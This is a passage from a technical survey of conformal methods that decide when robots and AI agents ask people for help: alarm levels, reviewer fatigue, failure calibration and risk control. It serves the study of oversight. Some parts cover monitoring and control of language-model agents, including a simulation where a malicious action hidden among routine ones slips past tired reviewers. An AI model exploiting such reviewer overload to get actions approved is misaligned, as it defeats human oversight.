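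With $\alpha$ = 10%, $w_0$ = 5% and $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the level for the first image is 2.5%. The level for the second is 3.3% if the first is flagged and 0.8% otherwise. With 99 calibration images, an ordinary conformal p-value cannot be below 1%, so if the first image is not flagged, no later image can be. With 9,999 calibration images, this happens if none of the first 21 images is flagged. A sequence $\gamma_k$ that decreases more slowly allows a longer run without a flag, but if its sum is finite, the level eventually falls below the smallest possible p-value.

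LORD++ controls the FDR if the inliers' p-values are independent of each other and of the outliers' p-values, and if an extra flag never lowers the significance level of a later test. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) relaxes independence to positive dependence between nearby tests. Conformal p-values from one fixed calibration set are positively dependent, but the dependence links every pair of tests in the stream, not only nearby ones.

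*CAP* (2024) warns that sharing a calibration set in this way may break online FDR control and recommends the calibration-conditional p-values of Bates and colleagues. If the images are independent, these p-values are independent once the calibration set is fixed, so LORD++ keeps its guarantee for, say, at least 90% of calibration sets. The adjustment also raises the smallest possible p-value, so the LORD++ test levels drop below it even sooner.

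## Choosing the false-alarm level at which an agent defers

The simplest way for an agent to act on these tests is to defer whenever the p-value is at most $\alpha$, so that the robot stops loading and asks a person. If each test covers a whole run, by ranking the run's highest score among the highest scores of ordinary runs, then $\alpha$ limits the chance that the robot asks for help needlessly during a familiar run.

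The false-alarm level $\alpha$ doesn't limit accidents. A robot may break a glass in a run that counts as ordinary, fail in an unfamiliar run that the detector misses, or ask for help when the glass is already falling. An engineer who lowers $\alpha$ from 5% to 1% for safety will probably get more accidents, because the robot will ask for help less often. Lin and colleagues argue that such decisions should depend on whether intervening now would change the outcome, and a p-value doesn't measure that.

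### A day's requests

Suppose the company's 1,000 robots do one run each per day, and 1% of the runs are novel. At a false-alarm level of 5%, the detector catches 80% of the novel runs. If ordinary scores follow a bell curve and novel scores follow the same curve shifted upwards, the detector catches only 46% of them at a level of 0.5%.

| Per day | Level of 5% | Level of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Needless requests | 50 | 5 |
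| Warranted requests | 8 | 4.6 |
| Share of requests that are warranted | 14% | 48% |
| Novel runs missed | 2 | 5.4 |
| Ordinary runs needed before any alarm is possible | 19 | 199 |
| Same, to certify the level with 95% confidence | 59 | 598 |

At the higher level, the company pays for each extra detection with about 13 needless requests.

Using the minimum calibration sizes has drawbacks. With 199 runs, one calibration set in 20 gives a false-alarm rate above 1.5%, which means more than 15 needless requests a day instead of five. With 598 runs, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so the average false-alarm rate is 0.17%, but the robots detect only about a third of the novel runs. One robot, recording one run per evening, would need more than a year and a half to collect 598. The fleet can collect them in a day, if its kitchens are exchangeable and someone confirms that the runs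 were ordinary.

Real detectors can lose far more power than the bell curves suggest. *PrefixGuard* (2026) tested a monitor for language-model agents, using a false-alarm limit of 10%. Of 48 trained versions, 25 raised no alarm on any test run. Successful calibration runs had often reached the monitor's highest risk state, so any threshold that met the limit had to lie above that state. On the most favourable benchmark, one setting caught 84% of failures and raised false alarms on 8.8% of successful runs.

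### Weighing interruptions against misses

Let $\nu$ be the share of novel runs, $c_F$ the cost of a needless interruption, and $c_M$ what the company saves on average by stopping a novel run. Write $B(\alpha)$ for the power at level $\alpha$. If the false-alarm rate equals $\alpha$, the expected cost per run is

$$(1-\nu)\,\alpha\,c_F + \nu\,\big(1 - B(\alpha)\big)\,c_M.$$

Raising $\alpha$ slightly adds needless interruptions at a rate of $(1-\nu)c_F$ and prevents misses at a rate of $\nu B'(\alpha)c_M$. At the best level the two are equal:

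$$B'(\alpha) = \frac{1-\nu}{\nu}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_M}.$$

The left side is the slope of the detector's trade-off (ROC) curve. Medical researchers use the same condition. *Deciding on Interferon-Free Treatment for Chronic Hepatitis C*, for example, uses it to choose the liver stiffness at which to treat a patient.

For the bell-curve detector, with 1% of runs novel, it gives these levels:

| Cost of a miss, in needless interruptions | Best level | Needless requests per day | Novel runs missed per day |
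|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.5% | 5 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 1.5% | 15 | 3.7 |
| 36 | 5% | 50 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10.8% | 107 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 38% | 373 | 0.15 |

A company that picks 5% out of habit is therefore acting as if a miss cost 36 times as much as an interruption. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* criticizes a popular default for medical cutoffs for the same reason, and recommends that researchers state their cost ratio. The best level also depends on the base rate. If only one run in 1,000 were novel, the best level for a cost ratio of 100 would drop from 10.8% to 1.5%.

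Conformal calibration supplies only the false-alarm rate, so the consequences of each error, the base rate and the power curve must come from elsewhere. *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) similarly argues that the choice of $\alpha$ for discoveries in physics depends on prior belief and the consequences of both errors, and that no single level suits every case. The power curve is probably the hardest to get, because it requires examples of novel runs. The engineers could put toys on the rack and measure how often the robot stops, but that would give the power only for toys.

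The consequences of a mistake also change during a run. The agent can easily undo picking up a mug, but not starting the machine with a cat inside. *Removable Defects* (2026) argues that a detector's threshold must move as the stakes rise, and calls a system that can't do this "mis-built". The engineers could use a higher false-alarm level for the decision to start the machine, but they would have to calibrate it on scores from the same point in earlier runs.

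### Reviewers who tire

The cost formula assumes that the person always decides correctly, however many requests came before, but studies of hospital alarms suggest otherwise. In an experiment with 30 participants, *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* found a correlation of −0.54 between perceived workload and the share of alarms people dealt with. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.

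Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what this could do to the oversight of a coding agent. The test set had 125 proposed actions, and a miss counted up to 50 times as much as a false alarm. Under this weighting, the best policy with a perfect reviewer was to send almost everything for review. Turan then assumed a reviewer who is fully reliable up to a certain number of reviews and loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50 reviews, sending every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 72% of the actions let 22% through. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and the simulation involved no human reviewers.

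The same curve, with a capacity of 25, gives the following for one reviewer who handles all 1,000 kitchens:

| Level | Requests per day | Novel runs detected | Novel runs the reviewer also handles correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 20 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 3% | 37 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 5% | 58 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| 10.8% | 115 | 8.9 | 4.5 |

If one miss is counted as being as bad as 100 interruptions, the formula for weighing the two gives a false-alarm level of 10.8%, which was the worst of the four levels. A tired reviewer is also easier to fool. In Turan's simulation, an attacker who hid one malicious action among 50 routine ones got it approved 40% of the time when the agent sent 88% of routine actions for review, and never when it sent 26%.

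The burden of an interruption depends on the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) derives a rule for reviewers who check AI drafts, in which the level of risk needed to justify a check rises when the queue is congested and falls when an undetected error would do more harm. The rule comes from a model, and following it means leaving more drafts unchecked when reviewers are busy.

### Three targets

A limit on false alarms per run suits a single robot, because its owner cares about that robot's own runs and the robot can't wait for other robots' p-values. The robot monitors STAC and FIPER use limits of this kind. Their experiments measured how often the alarm was right, but not how well a person would have dealt with it.

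For a fleet with a shared queue, the share of needless requests matters more, since reviewers who find nothing wrong nine times out of ten will stop looking closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that when most actions are harmless, false positives determine whether the queue remains usable. The company could limit the false discovery rate, but a strict limit is hard to meet when novelty is rare. To keep needless requests to at most 10%, the detector above would need a level of about 0.014%, which would catch only 13% of the novel runs and require some 7,000 calibration runs. A limit of about 50%, close to the 0.5% column in the first table, is more realistic.

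A small team may have time for only 20 reviews a day. It can set the level at 1.4% and expect 14 needless and six warranted requests, or it can review the 20 runs with the smallest p-values. The second method doesn't require exchangeability and never produces more than 20 reviews, but on a day without novel runs all 20 are needless. The p-values are still useful for ranking the runs because they put robots with different detectors on one scale.

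The alarm budget also has to be divided among the symptoms or households being monitored. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated a warning system for nine symptoms. When the system raised alarms for nausea before 10% of treatments, 28.5% of those alarms were correct, and they caught 34.5% of the cases. But with all nine symptoms included, it raised alarms before 35.7% of treatments. To get back to 10%, the researchers either gave each symptom an equal share of the alarms or used one risk threshold for all of them. The common threshold raised no alarms for nausea or anxiety. In the kitchens, a common $\alpha$ resembles the equal shares, since every household can expect about the same rate of needless requests. Sending the reviewers wherever the estimated risk is highest could leave some households without any alarms.

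If requests still exceed the team's capacity, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. It also suggests slipping known errors into the queue to see whether the reviewers catch them.

### Systems that ask for help

Some researchers have tested complete systems that ask a person for help, though mostly using something other than a novelty score to decide when to ask. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes robots that guess what a person wants, for example which bin a toy carrot belongs in. The robot plans an action for each plausible intention and asks only if the actions differ. The user can set separate limits on the probability of failure and the probability of asking, and calibration looks for settings that satisfy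 both. In simulations and on real robots, this method needed 5–30% less human help than the methods it was compared with.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, set an error budget that limits wrong actions instead of false alarms. Three language models debate a question for up to four rounds. The system answers once a lower bound on the chance of being right is high enough, and otherwise passes the question to a person. On the benchmarks where it acted regularly, it answered up to 84% of the questions itself and used only 9–12% of its error budget. On the hardest ones it mostly deferred. Its guarantee requires assumptions beyond exchangeability about how smoothly the chance of being right varies between similar debates.

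### How asking for help changes the data

When the robot asks for help, the person moves the cat, straightens a glass and perhaps finishes the top rack. The rest of the recording no longer shows what the robot would have done alone, so the run's highest score can't be used for calibration. The engineers might drop such runs and recalibrate on the ones the robot completed by itself.

This removes precisely the ordinary runs with the highest scores. If the first threshold stopped 5% of ordinary runs, the next one will stop 5% of the remaining 95% as well, so the false-alarm rate rises to 9.75%. With large calibration sets, the rate after $k$ recalibrations is

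$$1 - (1-\alpha)^{k+1},$$

which is 43% after ten. Each time, the engineers would see a correctly calculated 5% threshold.

A better plan is to choose some runs at random before they start, and let the robot continue past its alarms in those runs while a person watches. Once the engineers remove the runs that turn out to be novel, the rest are a fair sample of ordinary runs. If they choose one run in ten, the fleet needs about two days to collect the 199 runs required for a false-alarm level of 0.5%. This is a proposal, and it is reasonable only where the person can step in before anything breaks.

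Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, tested a related correction. Their robot learns from an expert but sees the expert's action only when it asks or when the expert steps in. After each action it sees, the robot adjusts its uncertainty and divides the adjustment by the probability of seeing that action, so an action it had a 10% chance of seeing counts ten times as much as one it was certain to see. In simulation and on a robot arm that wiped a surface, the robot asked more often after the expert switched to a new way of wiping. The method aims at a long-run error rate, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. It also can't correct for situations where the robot never gets feedback.

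Recalibrating has a different effect on a robot that learns from the answers. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) have a simulated robot ask an expert about every state that lies too far from those the expert has already labelled. They set the threshold once, using the states the robot visited before it had learned from the answers. As the labelled set grows, fewer states are far from it, so the robot asks less often. In a task of pushing a cylinder, the nominal request rate was 93%, but the robot asked about only 28% of the states over the whole training period and reached the expert's level in every trial. When they recalibrated periodically, the request rate stayed roughly constant, because a fixed share of the current states counted as novel each time.

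Firouzkouhi and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a parameter to tune and say that the formal guarantee fails because the policy changes and the states within a run depend on each other. Their robot asks the expert only after each run has ended, which saves the expert's time but would be too late to prevent harm during the run.

### An agent that defers on Bayesian grounds

A conformal rule reacts to a strange tablecloth and a cat in the same way if they get the same score. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that looks at the possible consequences instead. It defers to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent does the following:

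1. It updates the probabilities of many world-models, which are hypotheses about how actions lead to observations and rewards.
2. It takes the most probable models until they cover more than a share $\beta$ of the total probability, such as 95%. It then finds the plan with the best worst-case expected reward among these models, and calls that reward $Y$.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the reward $X$ that the mentor would get in that world.
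4. It draws a positive random number $Z$ and defers if $X > Y + Z$, or if $Y = 0$. Otherwise it follows its own cautious plan.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $X$ is 0.9, $Y$ is 0.6 and $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with probability 15%. If a cat on the rack lowers the worst case, $Y$, to 0.1, the probability rises to 40%. A new tablecloth doesn't change the probability if all plausible models agree that it is harmless.

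Even when Cohen and Hutter's agent doesn't ask its mentor, it avoids plans that any plausible model predicts will go badly, whereas the conformal rule leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged until the alarm. In unchanging conditions, a 5% rule may go on interrupting one familiar run in 20 forever. Cohen and Hutter prove that their agent's probability of asking falls to zero and that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. We can't use these long-run results to predict how often the agent will ask in the first thousand runs, but the conformal limit applies from the first run after calibration.

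Their safety theorem comes closer to a limit on accidents than $\alpha$ does. For any event in a chosen class, the designers can set $\beta$ so that, with probability as close to one as they like, the agent never causes the event unless it has already happened. They don't need to know which event to worry about. The mentor may still cause the event, and the theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models.

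The design is a mathematical construction, and in general no computer could carry out its calculations. In a forum post also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen adds that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting and would be less likely to do better than a human.

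## Guarantees about missed failures and harm

Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, a conformal p-value requires no model of what can go wrong. Without such a model, it cannot guarantee a limit on how often the robot misses a failure.

### Why ordinary data cannot limit misses

Any alarm rule that the engineers build from ordinary images alone, unless it flags everything, will miss some possible kind of outlier entirely, because that kind consists only of images the rule doesn't flag. Cats curled up in mixing bowls might be one such kind. The rule's power against these outliers is zero. More ordinary images or a better network would change which images go unflagged, but a rule with a 5% false-alarm rate still has to leave 95% of ordinary images unflagged.

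The power of any test, including one that raises some alarms at random, exceeds its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the inlier and outlier distributions. If that distance is 0.02, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches at most 7% of the outliers.

Learning theorists have reached similar conclusions about detectors in general. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) examines whether one algorithm could learn to detect many kinds of outlier, and proves that no distribution-free theory of this is possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when inliers and outliers can look the same, but obtains positive results under extra conditions, such as a minimum distance between the two groups. Such conditions are assumptions about the outliers,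 so inlier data alone cannot confirm them.

To limit misses, the engineers need some record of things going wrong, or of what the right action would have been.

### Calibrating on failures

Suppose the engineers have recorded $m$ failing runs. They can then reverse the test, so that the null hypothesis is that the new run will fail, and the robot carries on only if the evidence is against it. Let $F_1, \ldots, F_m$ be the highest scores of the failing runs and $S$ the highest score of the new one. The p-value is

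$$p_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le m : F_i \le S\}}{m+1},$$

and the monitor stays quiet only if $p_{\text{fail}} \le \varepsilon$. If a new failing run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the usual ranking argument shows that the monitor misses it with probability at most $\varepsilon$. With 39 recorded failures and a limit of 5%, the robot stops as soon as a score reaches the second-lowest of the 39.

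The false-alarm rate now depends on the detector. The bell-curve detector from the previous section caught 80% of novel runs with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If failing runs score like those novel runs, catching 95% of the failing runs requires flagging 20% of ordinary runs, which is almost 200 needless requests a day for the fleet. Catching 99% would require flagging 44% of ordinary runs.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to warn drivers. A model predicted the paths of nearby cars, and the system issued a warning if the predicted distance was too small compared with the distances predicted in past unsafe situations. Most of the experiments used only about 50 unsafe examples. On two driving datasets, the share of missed dangers stayed within the limit, and in many settings fewer than 1% of safe situations caused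 a warning.

Luo and colleagues also prove that a strict limit on missed failures is useless when too few failures have been recorded. If a rule uses only ranks and the limit on its miss rate is $\varepsilon$, then with $m$ recorded failures its false-alarm rate must be at least $1 - (m+1)\varepsilon$. With nine recorded failures and a 5% limit, at least half of all safe runs cause an alarm. A useful rule needs at least about $1/\varepsilon$ recorded failures, and they recommend about $1.5/\varepsilon$.

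The guarantee applies only when future failures resemble the recorded ones and occur in the same proportions. Suppose 95% of the recorded failures are dropped glasses, which the monitor always catches, and 5% are jammed doors, which it always misses. The miss rate is then 5%, as guaranteed. If half of next year's failures are jammed doors, the miss rate will be 50%. Some kinds of failure, such as one involving a cat, may not have been recorded at all.

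Interventions distort the record of failures as well as the record of ordinary runs. The failures that remain are mostly ones the monitor missed, which have low scores, so recalibrating on them alone would lower the threshold and produce more and more false alarms. The engineers also have to decide what counts as catching a failure, because an alarm that sounds after the glass has hit the floor comes too late to prevent the failure. They can, for example, use only the scores from before the last moment when a person could have helped.

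Luo and colleagues point out that misses may be correlated. A driver who meets one dangerous situation in a lifetime may not care about this, but a company with a large fleet could see many warnings fail together.

### Conformal risk control

A miss rate counts a chipped mug and a flooded kitchen as one failure each. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal calibration to losses of different sizes. Let $\lambda$ be a setting for the robot's caution, with larger values making it stop sooner, and let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss that run $i$ would have caused at that setting. If no loss exceeds $B$, the method chooses the least cautious setting that satisfies

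$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \cdots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The expected loss of a new exchangeable run is then at most $\alpha$.

Suppose the loss is the share of a rackful that the robot breaks, so $B = 1$. The engineers can use recordings of runs without a monitor to work out, for each setting, how much the robot would have broken before it stopped. With 99 runs and a limit of 2%, they choose the least cautious setting at which the robot would have broken at most one rackful in total across all 99 runs.

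The proof compares this choice with the choice of someone who also knows the new run's loss. That person can keep the average of all $n+1$ losses at or below $\alpha$, and because the runs are exchangeable, the new run is no worse on average than the others. The engineers don't know the new loss, so they assume it is $B$, which makes them at least as cautious. The last step of the proof requires that more caution never increases the loss. The method also needs a setting at which the loss is always acceptable, such as handing over the whole job.

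Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 gut images to keep the average share of missed polyp pixels below 10%. Over 1,000 random splits, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

More caution can sometimes add loss, which violates the condition. For example, a cautious robot might stop with a glass half gripped and drop it, where a bolder one would first have put it down. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$, whatever $\alpha$ the user chose. To restore the guarantee, they replace each run's loss with the largest loss it would have caused at the chosen setting or any more cautious one, but this can be very conservative.

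A less conservative repair averages the losses first, then requires the chosen setting and every more cautious one to meet the limit. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the two repairs and notes that averaging first gives a lower risk curve. However, the guarantee for this repair needs another condition to replace the missing one, that more caution never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof uses the missing condition only to establish a form of stability, meaning that one data point has little effect on the chosen setting. A stable method can therefore control the loss even when more caution sometimes increases it.

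The limit also applies to the average loss over all runs, so a single run can exceed it. A robot that breaks nothing on 98 evenings and a full rack on the other two has an average loss of 2%.

### Asking when several actions are plausible

If a person can label the right action in each situation, the engineers can calibrate on that directly. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did so in a system called KnowNo, for robots whose plans come from a language model. The model proposes four possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. KnowNo then does the following:

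1. In each of $n$ labelled situations, it records the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
2. It sets a threshold at the $l$-th smallest of these probabilities, where $l$ is the integer part of $(n+1)\varepsilon$.
3. In a new situation, it keeps every option whose probability is at least the threshold.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

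Suppose someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The model gives the plastic bowl a probability of 0.6 and the metal one 0.3. If the threshold is 0.2, both bowls remain as options and the robot asks which one to use. At a threshold of 0.4, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot would use it without asking.

If the person always answers correctly, the robot can choose wrongly only when the correct option is missing from the set, which has probability at most $\varepsilon$. In their experiments, Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 labelled situations and made the threshold stricter, so that the limit held with 99% confidence for that particular calibration set.

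For a task with many steps, the threshold is calibrated on the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action anywhere in the run, just as false alarms are calibrated on a run's highest score. The resulting threshold covers every step. Asking for help doesn't break this guarantee, because the calibration runs consist of correct actions and a correct answer keeps the new run on the same kind of path.

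In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences that the language model knew only in part. The target was 75% success over 50 runs. The "simple set" in the table adds options until their stated probabilities reach a chosen total, which Ren and colleagues tuned to give equally good plans:

| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request | Runs with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
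| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple set | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never ask | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo came close to its target by asking for help in nearly every run. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, it asked for help in 67% of cases with the main language model and in 86% with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that was biased towards certain answer letters. The limit also covers only the plan. With the main model, the robot had the right plan in 87% of kitchen trials but completed the task in 76%, because some of its movements failed.

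Ren and colleagues don't separately limit how often the robot asks for help. Lidard and colleagues add this limit by testing many combinations of a probability threshold and a "temperature", which spreads the model's probabilities out or concentrates them. They keep a combination only if they can reject both the hypothesis that the robot chooses wrongly too often and the hypothesis that it asks for help too often. If no combination passes, the method can't guarantee both limits with that predictor and amount of data.

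In a simulation of two vehicles choosing among narrow hallways, the robot asked for help in 27% of runs, compared with 58% for KnowNo, and its plans succeeded about equally often (86% and 87%). Over several steps, a wrong action can lead to situations absent from the calibration runs, so the limit on wrong actions has to be added to the limit on requests. For example, if the limit on wrong actions is 15%, the request rate has to be calibrated to 15% to keep requests within an overall limit of 30%.

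### Adjusting caution after each loss

When calibration runs are no guide to the future, the robot can still learn from what its own actions cost. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust an agent's caution after each action. If larger $\lambda$ means more caution (they mostly use the reverse), the rule is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

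where $\ell_t$ is the loss at step $t$, between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is the target and $\eta$ is a step size. It has the same form as Gibbs and Candès's rule for the alarm level, but it counts harm instead of alarms.

Adding up the changes over $T$ steps cancels all the intermediate values of $\lambda$ and leaves

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{\eta T}.$$

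This is plain arithmetic, true for any sequence of losses, so the data don't have to be exchangeable or even random. All that remains is to stop $\lambda$ from growing without limit. Suppose there is a setting $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ at or above which the agent causes no loss, for example because a person does the whole job. As soon as $\lambda$ reaches it, the losses stop and $\lambda$ falls, so it can never exceed $\lambda_{\text{safe}} + \eta$. If $\lambda_1$ is no higher than that either, the average loss is at most

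$$\alpha + \frac{(\lambda_{\text{safe}} - \lambda_1)/\eta + 1}{T}.$$

The theorem of Lekeufack and colleagues also covers fallbacks that take several steps to become safe, such as braking a vehicle.

Now let the loss be 1 if the robot breaks a glass during a run and 0 otherwise, with a target of 1%, $\eta = 0.1$, $\lambda_1 = 0$ and $\lambda_{\text{safe}} = 2$. The bound on the average loss is 1% plus $21/T$. After 10,000 runs the second term is only 0.2 percentage points, but the bound still allows the robot to break a glass in each of its first 21 runs. Starting at $\lambda_1 = 2$ reduces the second term to $1/T$, which corresponds to one glass instead of 21. But the person then does all the work at first, and each run without a breakage lowers $\lambda$ by only 0.001.

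A long period without breakages is also dangerous, because $\lambda$ keeps falling. After 10,000 such runs it would be at −10, and the robot could break 122 glasses in a row before reaching the safe setting. Keeping $\lambda$ from falling below zero prevents this. The upper bound still holds, since this change can only make the robot's setting more cautious, and the limit of 21 glasses beyond the target then applies to any stretch of runs.

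The rule needs to see the losses. Zhao and colleagues relax this with the correction for occasional feedback mentioned in the previous section. Their robot puts an interval around its own planned action and asks for help when the interval is too wide. At a step with feedback, it changes the interval's size by

$$\frac{\gamma}{p_t}(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size, $e_t$ is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and $p_t$ is the probability of getting feedback at that step. Without feedback, the size stays the same. Dividing by $p_t$ makes the average adjustment equal to what it would be with feedback at every step, so the long-run share of expert actions outside the intervals approaches $\alpha$. Zhao and colleagues state their bound for every sequence, but it can hold only on average over which steps get feedback, because by chance the expert might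 say nothing through a long series of errors. It also limits disagreement with the expert, which may or may not be harmful.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the rule to language-model agents. The agent gives each possible action a usefulness score. Several weaker models also score each action, and an action's penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and for a cautious default action. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness minus $\lambda$ times the penalty, so a large enough $\lambda$ makes it choose the default.

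They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 supervised, and a loss meant committing more ethical violations than the available choices required. These are the results for one game, averaged over ten attempts of 100 steps:

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
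| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No control | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The arithmetic allows for the small excess at 5% and 10%. If $\lambda$ ends 0.12 above its starting value, the average loss after 100 steps with $\eta = 0.1$ is 1.2 points above the target. The rates depend on separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 to identify the violations, so a systematic error in those calls would carry over to the rule. Overman and Bayati show that late feedback has little effect on the guarantee, since a delay of ten runs would raise the number of glasses the robot may break from 21 to 31. They also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because an agent cannot learn how cautious to be from a loss that must never happen.

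Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, object to long-run averages for a similar reason. In their example, at most 5% of the answers a hospital releases from its medical assistant may be faulty, and a cluster of early errors is already a breach of contract. For each of several confidence thresholds, they collect evidence by betting that fewer than 5% of the answers above it are faulty. The assistant releases only answers above a threshold that has enough evidence, and it releases nothing until some threshold does. With high probability, the share of faulty answers among those released then stays below 5% plus a margin at every point in the stream.

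The margin shrinks as the assistant releases more answers. The proof also assumes that higher confidence never means a higher error rate and that error rates stay fairly stable. An automatic check must grade every proposed answer, even those the assistant doesn't release. This is possible for text, but the kitchen robot would have to pick up a glass to find out whether it would drop it.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

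An agent often already has a way of acting that people accept, and the question is how far a new version may depart from it. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, answer this with data from the trusted policy alone. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability that the trusted policy takes action $a$, and $\pi_1(a)$ the probability under the new one, the agent uses a mixture proportional to

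$$\min\big(\pi_1(a),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a)\big).$$

For a small enough $\beta$ this is the trusted policy, and for a large one it is the new policy.

Suppose the robot can pick up a glass slowly, which breaks 1% of glasses, or quickly, which breaks 10%. The trusted policy is quick 10% of the time, so it breaks 1.9% of glasses. The new policy is quick 90% of the time, so it breaks 9.1%. With $\beta = 0.8$, the robot is quick 44% of the time and breaks about 5%.

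The engineers don't know the breakage rates, but they have the trusted policy's records and know how often each policy would choose each action. They can therefore reweight the records as in the correction for shifted data, but here they can calculate the weights exactly. They also count the unseen next glass as broken and give it the largest possible weight. They then raise $\beta$ from its lowest value and stop just before the weighted average loss would exceed the limit. With 1,000 records that match the true rates and a limit of 5%, they stop at about $\beta = 0.67$, where the robot is quick 40% of the time.

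More departure from the trusted policy doesn't always mean more loss, so the proof needs stability instead. If replacing one record changes $\beta$ by a relative amount of $\varepsilon$ on average, the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B - \alpha)\,\varepsilon.$$

For a limit of 5%, losses of at most 1 and changes of 1%, this is 5.95%. The result assumes exact weights. After several rounds of improvement, these require too much computation, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them.

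In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic test modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules for a valid sequence. The method limited this rate, and the designs still improved. With moderate limits, above 60%, the controlled model found slightly better designs than the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

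The guarantee assumes that the situations the agent meets don't change, but a robot that grips faster may meet different ones a few steps later. The engineers could treat a whole run as one action, but the probability ratios of the steps would then multiply. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives a ratio of almost 14,000 for the run, and few records of the trusted policy would help them assess such a run.

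### What each method requires

| Method | Data required | Main assumptions | Quantity bounded | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration on failures | Recorded failures | New failures are exchangeable with recorded ones | Chance of missing a failure | One failing run |
| Conformal risk control | Loss of each run at every level of caution | Exchangeable runs; more caution never adds loss | Expected loss | One new run |
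| KnowNo | Correct actions in recorded runs | Independent runs from the same source; correct answers from people | Chance of a wrong action | One new run |
| KnowNo's approach with a second limit | Same | Same | Chance of a wrong action and chance of a request | One new run |
| Conformal decision theory | Loss after every action | A safe fallback | Average loss | Long run |
| Imitation with intermittent feedback | Expert's action at some steps | Known probability of feedback | Share of expert actions outside the intervals | Long run |
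| Conformal Selective Acting | Automatic check of every proposed output | Fairly stable error rates that don't rise with confidence | Share of released outputs that are faulty | Every point in the stream, with a margin |
| Conformal Policy Control | Actions and losses under a trusted policy | Unchanged situations; known action probabilities; stable calibration | Expected loss of the new policy | Next action |
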